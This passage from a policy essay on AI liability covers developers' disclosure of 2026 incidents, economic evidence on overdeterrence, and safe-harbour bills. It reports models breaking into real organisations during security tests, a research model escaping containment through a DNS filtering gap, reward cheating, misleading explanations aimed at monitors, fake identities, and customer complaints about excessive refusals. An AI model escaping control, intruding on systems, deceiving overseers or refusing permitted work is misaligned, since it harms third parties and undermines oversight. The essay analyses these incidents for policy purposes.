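AI companies built their own research teams even though they knew about Haugen's leak. The report that Currier reposted says that OpenAI and Anthropic later invested heavily in researchers to study the effects of their models. The 2026 verdicts may make companies less willing to do this. The National CIO Review describes growing concern that technology companies will cut sensitive research or restrict access to data when the findings create legal risk.

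### Lawyers and cyberattack investigations

Companies that suffer cyberattacks have faced a similar problem for longer. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a breach that had exposed data on about 100 million people. Customers suing a company could therefore use a report meant to help it repair its defences.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Lawyers often took charge of companies' cybersecurity investigations, hoping that legal privilege would keep the findings confidential. Some told investigators not to recommend improvements, and lawyers increasingly told them not to write a final report at all. Many lawyers also refused to share written findings with insurers, who could have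 used them to learn which precautions work.

The interviews show that companies still investigated attacks, since they had to get their systems running again, but wrote down and shared less of what they learned. The interviews don't measure how many later attacks better reports would have prevented. Insurers now want to avoid repeating this loss of information with AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim involving an AI agent.

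### What developers disclosed after July 2026

Public disclosures of break-ins by AI models suggest that fear of liability does not strongly discourage disclosure. Over less than three weeks in late July and early August, such disclosures implicated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in unauthorised activity during security tests, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026). No law clearly required OpenAI to announce its part in the Hugging Face incident, and KQED noted that there was no general duty to tell the public about such failures.

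| Developer | What its models did during tests | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI announced it, five days after Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown AI |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Late July | Anthropic searched its own test runs |
| Meta | Broke into another company | By early August | Meta disclosed it after an outside tester's mistake |
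| Google | Broke into three companies | September | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked |

OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, because Hugging Face was already looking for the attacker. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose. It reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found break-ins going back to April, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*.

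Four developers' disclosures can be compared because one company, Irregular, tested models for all of them. In late July, it told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had breached real systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the public learned of the breaches in stages over seven weeks. Google was the last to confirm its model's break-ins, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it, according to *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (Origo, 2026). Google said that its model, Gemini, had done no damage and had stopped when it detected that the systems were real. It also said that it had notified US federal authorities and the three companies whose systems Gemini had breached.

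Fear of lawsuits could explain Google's public silence, but embarrassment or a sincere belief that the matter was minor would explain it just as well. The comparison shows that developers with similar news and no clear duty to publish it can disclose it weeks apart.

#### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The disclosures led to government investigations, especially of OpenAI. Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 9 September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry with 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its account (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). California served a subpoena at the end of September.

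Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Mint reports that the FTC also planned to demand information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. An outside evaluator that finds a danger may therefore have to give its evidence to an enforcement agency, which could make developers more hesitant to give evaluators access.

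Some information that developers volunteered soon appeared in court. California's November complaint uses OpenAI's admissions about losing control of its agents, and OpenAI has cited its published technical report in its defence.

Attorneys general including those of Florida, Texas and Utah demanded that OpenAI halt the tests behind the incident until it showed it could run them responsibly, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*. In one of eight coordinated state suits, Arkansas has asked a court to halt OpenAI's testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

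Stopping badly contained tests may be sensible, since one harmed Hugging Face. But OpenAI was running that test to measure how well its models could hack, which a careful developer needs to know before a release. If courts punish such tests more readily than the release of untested models, developers will have a reason to test less.

#### Did developers test or disclose less?

Public evidence shows no general retreat from disclosure by early December. OpenAI disclosed more incidents in late September, after Alabama had issued its subpoena and Hawley had opened his inquiry. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the company's agents had behaved unexpectedly on websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it was continuing to review its models' activity, notify affected organisations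 and publish its findings. It also asked Congress for mandatory testing standards and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

In late August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a new kind of external evaluation with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and other partners that lets outsiders test a model on confidential questions without revealing the questions to Google. This is a sign that Google still welcomes some outside testing. However, the model was one of its smaller ones, and the announcement came before the public knew about Gemini's break-ins.

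This record supports only limited conclusions. A company under subpoena gains less from silence, because investigators may obtain the documents anyway. OpenAI's request for mandatory reporting also fits the theory that voluntary disclosure puts a developer at a disadvantage, because a developer that reports would stand out less if every developer had to. The public sees only the incidents that developers disclose or outsiders discover. There is no public count of the tests each company ran before and after July, or of those it decided not to run.

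A company can also limit what outside investigators examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research at first had two days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI later extended to six. According to *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), their investigation did not cover a later episode in which agents may have compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, or the staffing and cultural decisions that allowed the earlier failures. OpenAI may have had good reasons for those limits, including a shortage of time, but the limits also excluded matters that could interest a plaintiff.

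States filed most of the cases that cite rogue agents in October and November, and no court has yet decided how much a developer's own disclosures will count against it. If OpenAI pays heavily because of what it published, other companies may publish less in 2027.

Developers could also keep fewer records. Anthropic was able to find its break-ins because it still had the records of its test runs. EDRM reports that neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by early August had noticed anything. If Anthropic had routinely deleted those records, it and the victims might never have learned of the break-ins.

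## Evidence on whether liability makes developers too cautious

No study has isolated the effect of sanctions on frontier AI developers, but economists have evidence from older industries, mostly from comparing places or periods with different liability rules. Liability discouraged useful work in some of these industries and prompted companies to invent safer products in others.

### Doctors and defensive medicine

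Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied every elderly patient treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990 under Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. Some states limited malpractice liability during those years. Direct limits, such as caps on damages, reduced spending on these patients by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. This suggests that doctors had been ordering care that did their patients little good.

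Damages alone can't easily explain so large an effect. A Cato Institute research brief puts the cost of malpractice insurance, which covers both damages and legal defence, at only about 0.3% of health spending. But insurance doesn't give doctors back the time they lose to a lawsuit. *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) found that reforms that reduce the time and conflict of defending a claim can also substantially reduce defensive medicine. Subpoenas that occupied an AI developer's researchers for months could similarly make the developer more cautious, even if an insurer paid all the damages.

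They also found that fear of lawsuits affects diagnosis more than treatment. That fear apparently led doctors to test more, but it may lead AI developers to test less. A clear scan helps a doctor defend the care of one patient, whereas a bad test result can help everyone who sues over the same AI model.

Later research casts doubt on how general the finding is. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office applied the same method to a wider range of illnesses and found no evidence that liability limits reduced spending. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman, who wrote the Cato brief, studied nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending did not fall significantly, and Medicare spending on doctors' services rose by about 4%.

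### Manufacturers and research spending

In 1993, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published a study of whether liability discourages companies from developing new products. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each firm's exposure by the cost of its liability insurance. Firms with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. At the average level of exposure, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research spent 4.6%. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, which fits the idea that firms were redesigning their products to be safer.

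The effect shrank as liability costs rose and turned negative once they were very high relative to sales. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reports that ten industry groups were at or near that threshold in the mid-1980s.

Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that cause and effect are hard to separate. He and Moore also found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike novel technology. If so, research may raise a firm's liability costs, and the two would be correlated even if liability did nothing to encourage research.

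According to Geistfeld, a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at large US companies found that more than half of the companies had added safety features because of liability, while about 20% had decided not to introduce new products. The survey could not establish whether the abandoned products would have done more good than harm.

Legal costs can drive a useful product off the market even when the company wins in court, as two medical examples show. Viscusi reports that G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending Copper-7, a contraceptive device, against four lawsuits. The device's annual sales were only $11 million, so the company withdrew it. Merrell Dow's legal expenses over Bendectin, then the only approved drug for morning sickness, almost equalled annual sales before the company had lost a single case, and it stopped selling the drug. In 2013 the Food and Drug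 Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients again under another name.

### Medical devices and their suppliers

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that medical device patenting fell significantly in states that limited doctors' malpractice liability, compared with other states. Doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that injure fewer patients, so companies have more reason to invent them. A hospital that could be sued over a chatbot's advice might likewise pay more for a safer model.

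Their study of medical implants found a large effect in the opposite direction. Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Similar suits followed over silicone breast implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers, including those whose products had caused no trouble.

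In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' safety problems would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. DuPont's own research on polymers did not suffer, because implants made up only a small part of its market.

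In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. Their study is strong evidence that liability reduced innovation, but it does not establish that society lost overall, because the estimate does not subtract any benefit from fewer product failures.

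Galasso and Luo expect the same problem to arise in AI, where a few large suppliers may serve many small companies. Suppose a frontier developer earns $2 million a year from start-ups that build therapy apps on its model. If it faces a 1% annual chance of paying $500 million in place of a bankrupt start-up, its expected loss is $5 million a year. It would be better off banning therapy apps, even if they were worth $20 million a year to patients. The ban would hardly change the developer's total revenue, so nobody would notice it in the accounts.

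Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) studied lawsuits against device makers themselves, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a major set of lawsuits was active, about seven years on average, defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the same category. Rivals in that category also slowed down, but by less.

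The effect did not spread to other categories, and it disappeared soon after the litigation ended. Patenting did not fall, and the devices companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than the earlier ones. Some of the delay may come from lawyers' advice, because a redesign can look like an admission that the original was defective. Failing products could also have caused both the lawsuits and the delays, but Galasso and Luo's result held up when they checked it against a 2008 Supreme Court ruling that shielded some devices from state-law claims.

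A seven-year slowdown could matter more in AI, because developers replace their models several times a year.

### Childhood vaccines and light aircraft

In the 1980s, many American parents blamed the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for brain damage in their children. The vaccine's makers faced nine lawsuits over these claims between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Later studies found no good evidence that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

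In 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates families for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue, and *Bruesewitz* held that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design at all. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied the 1986 law and two other policies that made existing vaccines more profitable. Galasso and Luo report that she found a 2.5-fold rise in clinical trials of new vaccines. Some of that rise may be due to the other two policies, which increased demand, rather than to liability protection. Vaccine shortages returned in the early 2000s despite the protection, so liability was not the only reason companies had left the market.

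Geistfeld warns that a fall in demand for vaccines does not by itself prove that liability was excessive, because a higher price may reflect real injuries. But much of the harm alleged from the whooping-cough vaccine was probably not real, and vaccination also protects people who never pay for a dose. The vaccine is the clearest example of overdeterrence in this section, and it fits Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits that a producer cannot capture.

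The evidence from light aircraft is weaker. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 small planes in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, which could involve planes built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production, and the industry shipped about 2,800 planes in 2000.

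That was still only about a sixth of the 1978 total. Recession, fuel prices and a large stock of durable used planes had also hurt sales, and the economy was booming in the late 1990s. The before-and-after comparison therefore cannot show how much the law contributed.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) made a more careful comparison, using the fact that a manufacturer's liability for a plane ended when the plane turned 18. The chance of an accident then fell by roughly 14%, apparently because owners flew a little less and chose safer trips. Liability had led owners to take less care because they could expect the manufacturer to pay. Users of AI agents can also influence the risk, for instance by choosing which accounts an agent may open, but the people whose systems the agent breaks into cannot.

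### Why the results differ

| Evidence | Change in liability | Result | Did liability overdeter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler and McClellan, heart patients | Lower for doctors | Spending fell 5–9%, with no substantial effect on health | Yes, though later studies disagree |
| Viscusi and Moore, manufacturers | Varied between firms | More research at moderate exposure, less at very high exposure | Only at very high exposure |
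| Galasso and Luo, malpractice reform | Lower for doctors | Fewer device patents | No; liability had encouraged innovation |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Higher for suppliers | Implant patents fell 36% | Probably |
| Galasso and Luo, device lawsuits | Higher for companies facing suits | New products fell about 40% for a time, and later devices were safer | Unclear |
| Childhood vaccines | Lower for makers | More trials of new vaccines | Yes |
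| Light aircraft | Lower for makers of old planes | Partial recovery in production, fewer accidents | Plausibly |

Much of the difference comes from how large the liability is relative to sales. Searle's legal bill for Copper-7 was about 14% of the product's revenue. The same share of Anthropic's revenue would have been about $4.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and no court has ordered a frontier developer to pay close to that for harm done by a model. By this measure, Anthropic probably belongs with the manufacturers whose liability encouraged research, while a small company that offers AI companionship or therapy is much closer to Searle.

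Uncertainty can make even a moderate risk expensive to insure. During the American insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, premium revenue tripled while insurers offered much less coverage. Geistfeld cites surveys in which insurers charged extra whenever they could not estimate the probability or size of a loss. Frontier AI creates this kind of uncertainty, since courts have yet to decide who pays when an AI agent escapes. A few clear rulings could conceivably make insurance cheaper by reducing this uncertainty, even if they went against developers.

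Whether the victims are customers also matters. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the case for product liability is weak for many products, because buyers avoid dangerous ones and companies improve safety to keep their sales. They found no statistical evidence that liability had made cars, light aircraft or the whooping-cough vaccine safer. Viscusi also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who credited limits on liability with preventing 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. However, states that adopted the limits may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

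Most of these industries mainly endangered their own customers or patients rather than strangers, so the evidence applies better to bad medical advice from a chatbot than to an engineered pandemic. None of the studies examined a product whose worst failure could kill large numbers of strangers and bankrupt its maker.

### Forecasts about California's laws

Opponents of SB 1047, California's first major bill on frontier AI, predicted severe overdeterrence. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and would have let the attorney general sue those that did not. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would require large developers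 to do safety testing they had already promised to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it never took effect and there is no evidence of how developers would have responded to it.

Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Anthropic had endorsed it, but Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that it could squeeze out start-ups, slow innovation and entrench the biggest companies.

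Developers have shown little sign of slowing down since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In June, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reported that both companies were releasing larger models and preparing to sell shares while warning about the technology. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites figures that OpenAI gave investors. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, so its operating costs rose by more than 25%, from $15 billion to $19 billion. Anthropic signed a $10 billion deal for computing power in August.

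This record contradicts any forecast that SB 53 would stop large developers from investing. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how much they would have invested without the law. It also does not settle McCune's point about start-ups. SB 53's revenue threshold makes harm to them less likely, but the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether start-ups have been harmed.

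SB 53 is also a poor test of whether the heavier liability in SB 1047 would have slowed developers down, because SB 53's fines are small and it imposes no liability for disasters.

### Why developers paused in 2026

| Date in 2026 | What the developer did | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol | Export controls on Anthropic, a government request to OpenAI |
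| July | Both companies paused some evaluations | Their models had broken into real computer systems |
| August | OpenAI slowed work on a new model, Astra, and paused some training for two weeks | Astra might be a "critical" hacking risk, and safeguards had to catch up |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had escaped a restricted environment |
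| By November | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training a recent model | Safety standards and security |

Government pressure explains the June delays. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models, and that OpenAI delayed its release at the government's request. Neither measure required a lawsuit or proof of harm. In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026), investors and executives said they wanted rules instead of such case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, supported clear regulation but complained that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

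In July both companies were responding to what their models had just done (Fortune, 2026). They said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. With the Hugging Face intrusion already public, another one would have been dangerous and would also have made recklessness much easier to prove, so concern for safety and fear of sanctions were both reasons to pause.

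#### The August pause

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal safety rules from April 2025, requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed down because of this rule.

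By 18 August, OpenAI had gone further by pausing reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Sam Altman said the company wanted its safety and security standards to keep up with "extremely rapid" progress, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

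The fine under SB 53 can hardly explain this decision. OpenAI adopted the rule about five months before Newsom signed the law, and it addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond those duties. Even if breaking the *Preparedness Framework* could lead to a fine, $1 million is small compared with the cost of a pause. OpenAI's operating costs averaged about $2.9 billion every two weeks in the second quarter, so if the pause wasted only 1% of that, it cost $29 million.

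Fear of larger sanctions may have played a part. State attorneys general were already pressing OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI would be unlikely to publicly cite fear of lawsuits, since plaintiffs could quote the statement, so its silence about liability is only weak evidence that liability did not matter.

Comparing OpenAI with its rivals suggests that the law was not the deciding factor in its pause. Anthropic was subject to the same California statute and had also disclosed break-ins. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its risk report. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up. Unlike these rivals, OpenAI had caused the best-known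 incident and had Astra. Both facts would increase its fear of sanctions as well as its own view of the danger, so the comparison cannot separate the two motives.

刘 reports that some online commentators suspected the pause was marketing, or that developers would start citing safety to explain disappointing training runs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether safety was the real reason. But the pause came when investors were already unhappy that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so the company had a reason to hurry. It also accepted new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and tighter security that caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

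#### Was OpenAI too cautious?

On 1 September, 25 days after announcing the Astra slowdown, OpenAI said it would soon release the model broadly, but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was meanwhile updating its Fable and Mythos models, partly because customers had complained that they refused too many requests. Paying customers, at least, can therefore push back against the kind of excessive refusal that Ramakrishnan fears liability would cause.

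The next incident suggests that the August precautions were too weak. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's emergency shutdown also failed. The company paused training again and later rebuilt its systems so that frontier models train without live internet access.

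By November, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow the company's releases. The company's stated reason is again its own view of the danger. Whether this delay is excessive depends on what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if released earlier, which outsiders cannot know.

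### Staff who doubt that their models are safe

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

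The two main concerns in the report were technical. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to get its reward by cheating, and some of the most advanced models gave misleading explanations that seemed intended to satisfy human monitors. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. None of the reported concerns involved lawsuits or fines. Outside evidence partly supports the technical concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

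The report is better evidence of staff opinion than of company decisions. Alarmed staff may be more willing to talk to a journalist, and safety researchers would not normally discuss legal risk with the board. Anthropic replied that it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic had already delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for a recent model while it strengthened security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

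Keeping a model private does not prove that a company is being cautious. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2. But it also told Axios that training exploratory models without intending to release them was standard practice, and its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If the danger is losing control of a model during internal use, sanctions that apply only to public releases would not address it. Klonick observes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover internal use.

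Some insiders fear that developers are deterred too little. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees were more concerned. If he is right, current sanctions are too weak to outweigh the rewards of racing, as in Tan's model of two rivals.

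Investors may also add some pressure. In early trading on the day of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A single fall cannot show whether investors feared an accident, slower releases or something unrelated.

Better evidence will be hard to get. Economists could study malpractice because thousands of doctors treated similar patients under different state laws. A handful of frontier developers sell much the same models in every state, so a strict law in one state can change what they release everywhere, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Smaller companies that build medical or companion apps on those models would be easier to study. If a court held a frontier developer liable for one such app, researchers could count how many other apps in the same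 field lost access to its models, much as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices.

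## Rules that limit the size and reach of sanctions

Legislators have proposed limits on sanctions without waiting for such evidence. In 2026 Illinois considered a bill that would have freed frontier developers from most liability for disasters. California passed a law on safety audits, but only after legislators removed the first version's protection from lawsuits. Other proposals would cap damages, spread them among developers or shorten exclusions from public contracts.

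### A defence for reasonable precautions

The simplest limit lets a developer avoid liability if it took reasonable precautions. Slabe's proposed criminal offence includes such a defence, and the AI Agent Accountability Act works in much the same way. The defence protects a careful developer from paying ruinous sums for an accident it could not reasonably have prevented. But developers then don't pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so they will release some models that do more harm than good. Weil and the Future of Life Institute therefore reject the defence for the most serious dangers, and Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would not allow it at all.

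The burden of proof matters a great deal. Victims who must prove that a developer was careless may lack the evidence, but a developer that must prove it was careful, as under Slabe's offence, may fail to convince a jury even if it was.

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule between these two, which would keep negligence but let a victim take a case to the jury by showing that the model had clearly malfunctioned, even without other evidence of carelessness. A malfunction would be behaviour that would count as a serious crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Courts could also count behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encouraged a user to kill himself would qualify under either test.

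Ramakrishnan's rule is weaker than a true presumption of fault. Suppose a model defrauds a pensioner, who shows the jury the model's messages. With a presumption of fault, the developer would lose unless it produced evidence of its care. Ramakrishnan's rule lets the jury infer carelessness from the messages but doesn't require it to, and the pensioner still has the burden of proof.

Courts already draw similar inferences from accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone was negligent, and many states do so for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan thinks people harmed by AI need the same help because they may struggle to find an expert witness. Many outside specialists used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them.

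The rule gives developers a reason to test, because a developer without test records has little evidence to show a jury that it was careful. But frontier models sometimes misbehave despite every reasonable precaution. If juries nearly always treated a model's misconduct as proof of the developer's carelessness, the rule would become strict liability in practice and cause the overdeterrence that Ramakrishnan wants to avoid.

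#### Harms that negligence law ignores

The inference helps only victims to whom the developer owed a duty of care, and negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts giving market tips. Anyone who loses money by following the tips has no claim against the trader. Under existing law, people defrauded by an AI model would likewise have no claim against its developer, though most people would see a great difference between the two cases.

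He would therefore widen the duty of care to cover model behavior equivalent to crimes and deliberate wrongs. One of his examples resembles the Hugging Face incident. In it, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend heavily to investigate the threat and protect itself. Tort law currently offers no remedy for this, so a court would have to borrow from the federal hacking statute.

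This would widen the reach of sanctions, but Ramakrishnan tries to keep the extension narrow. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, partly because users attached to an old model might sue when its developer withdrew it. He also suggests that many other companies in the supply chain be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. A similar limit might have persuaded DuPont to keep selling materials to implant makers.

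### Safe harbours earned by certification

A developer that relies on a reasonable-precautions defence learns only after an accident whether its precautions were reasonable. A safe harbour removes some of this uncertainty by stating the conditions in advance.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to be certified by one of them and audited every year. In return, nobody could sue it in tort for harm done by people who misused its models. The developer would lose this protection if it stopped meeting the standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The government could also withdraw the licence of a body that ignored violations.

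Ball compares frontier AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI developers likewise should not be held responsible for everything people do with their systems. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, victims receive about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine fund.

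The comparison with telephones has limits, because a model might help someone plan a fraud, which a phone company does not do, and the model's developer can train it to refuse. Under Ball's proposal, a certified developer that was merely careless about this training would owe the victims nothing.

But Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by other people. If a model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, he thinks its developer should probably face liability. The safe harbour would therefore not cover the Hugging Face incident.

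#### California's SB 813

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a California bill, SB 813, based on a similar idea. The version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have given much broader protection than Ball's proposal. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would have protected both the developer of a certified model and businesses that used the model.

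The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars onto public streets anyway. If one of them kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue the company or the developer. The committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Businesses using the model might also avoid looking, since knowing about a danger could help to prove intent. Certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to attract them.

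In the release example, a certifier might require only the $4 million safeguards. A developer with complete immunity would then buy only those, even though the $7 million package is better for society. It would also have no financial reason to fix a flaw it discovered after certification.

The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill, arguing that a company could already cite its compliance with a good standard in court, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard was bad. The state Chamber of Commerce also opposed it, objecting to vague terms such as "heightened care", and technology companies complained that the certifying bodies would exclude industry. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. The academics and civil-society experts who supported the bill believed that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency.

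McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Later drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), dropped the presumption as well. Under the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state has until 2028 to set criteria for the auditors. The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment terms can't depend on the result.

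A careful developer can therefore use a good audit to help persuade a jury, but a bad audit does not protect a careless developer. The law reduces deterrence only slightly, but it gives developers little certainty and does not require them to hire an auditor. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists AI safety groups among the supporters of the version without legal protection and technology trade associations among the opponents. BSA, which represents software companies, called the system premature because California does not generally require private companies to audit their AI.

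#### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois considered a safe harbour that required no outside certifier. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026).

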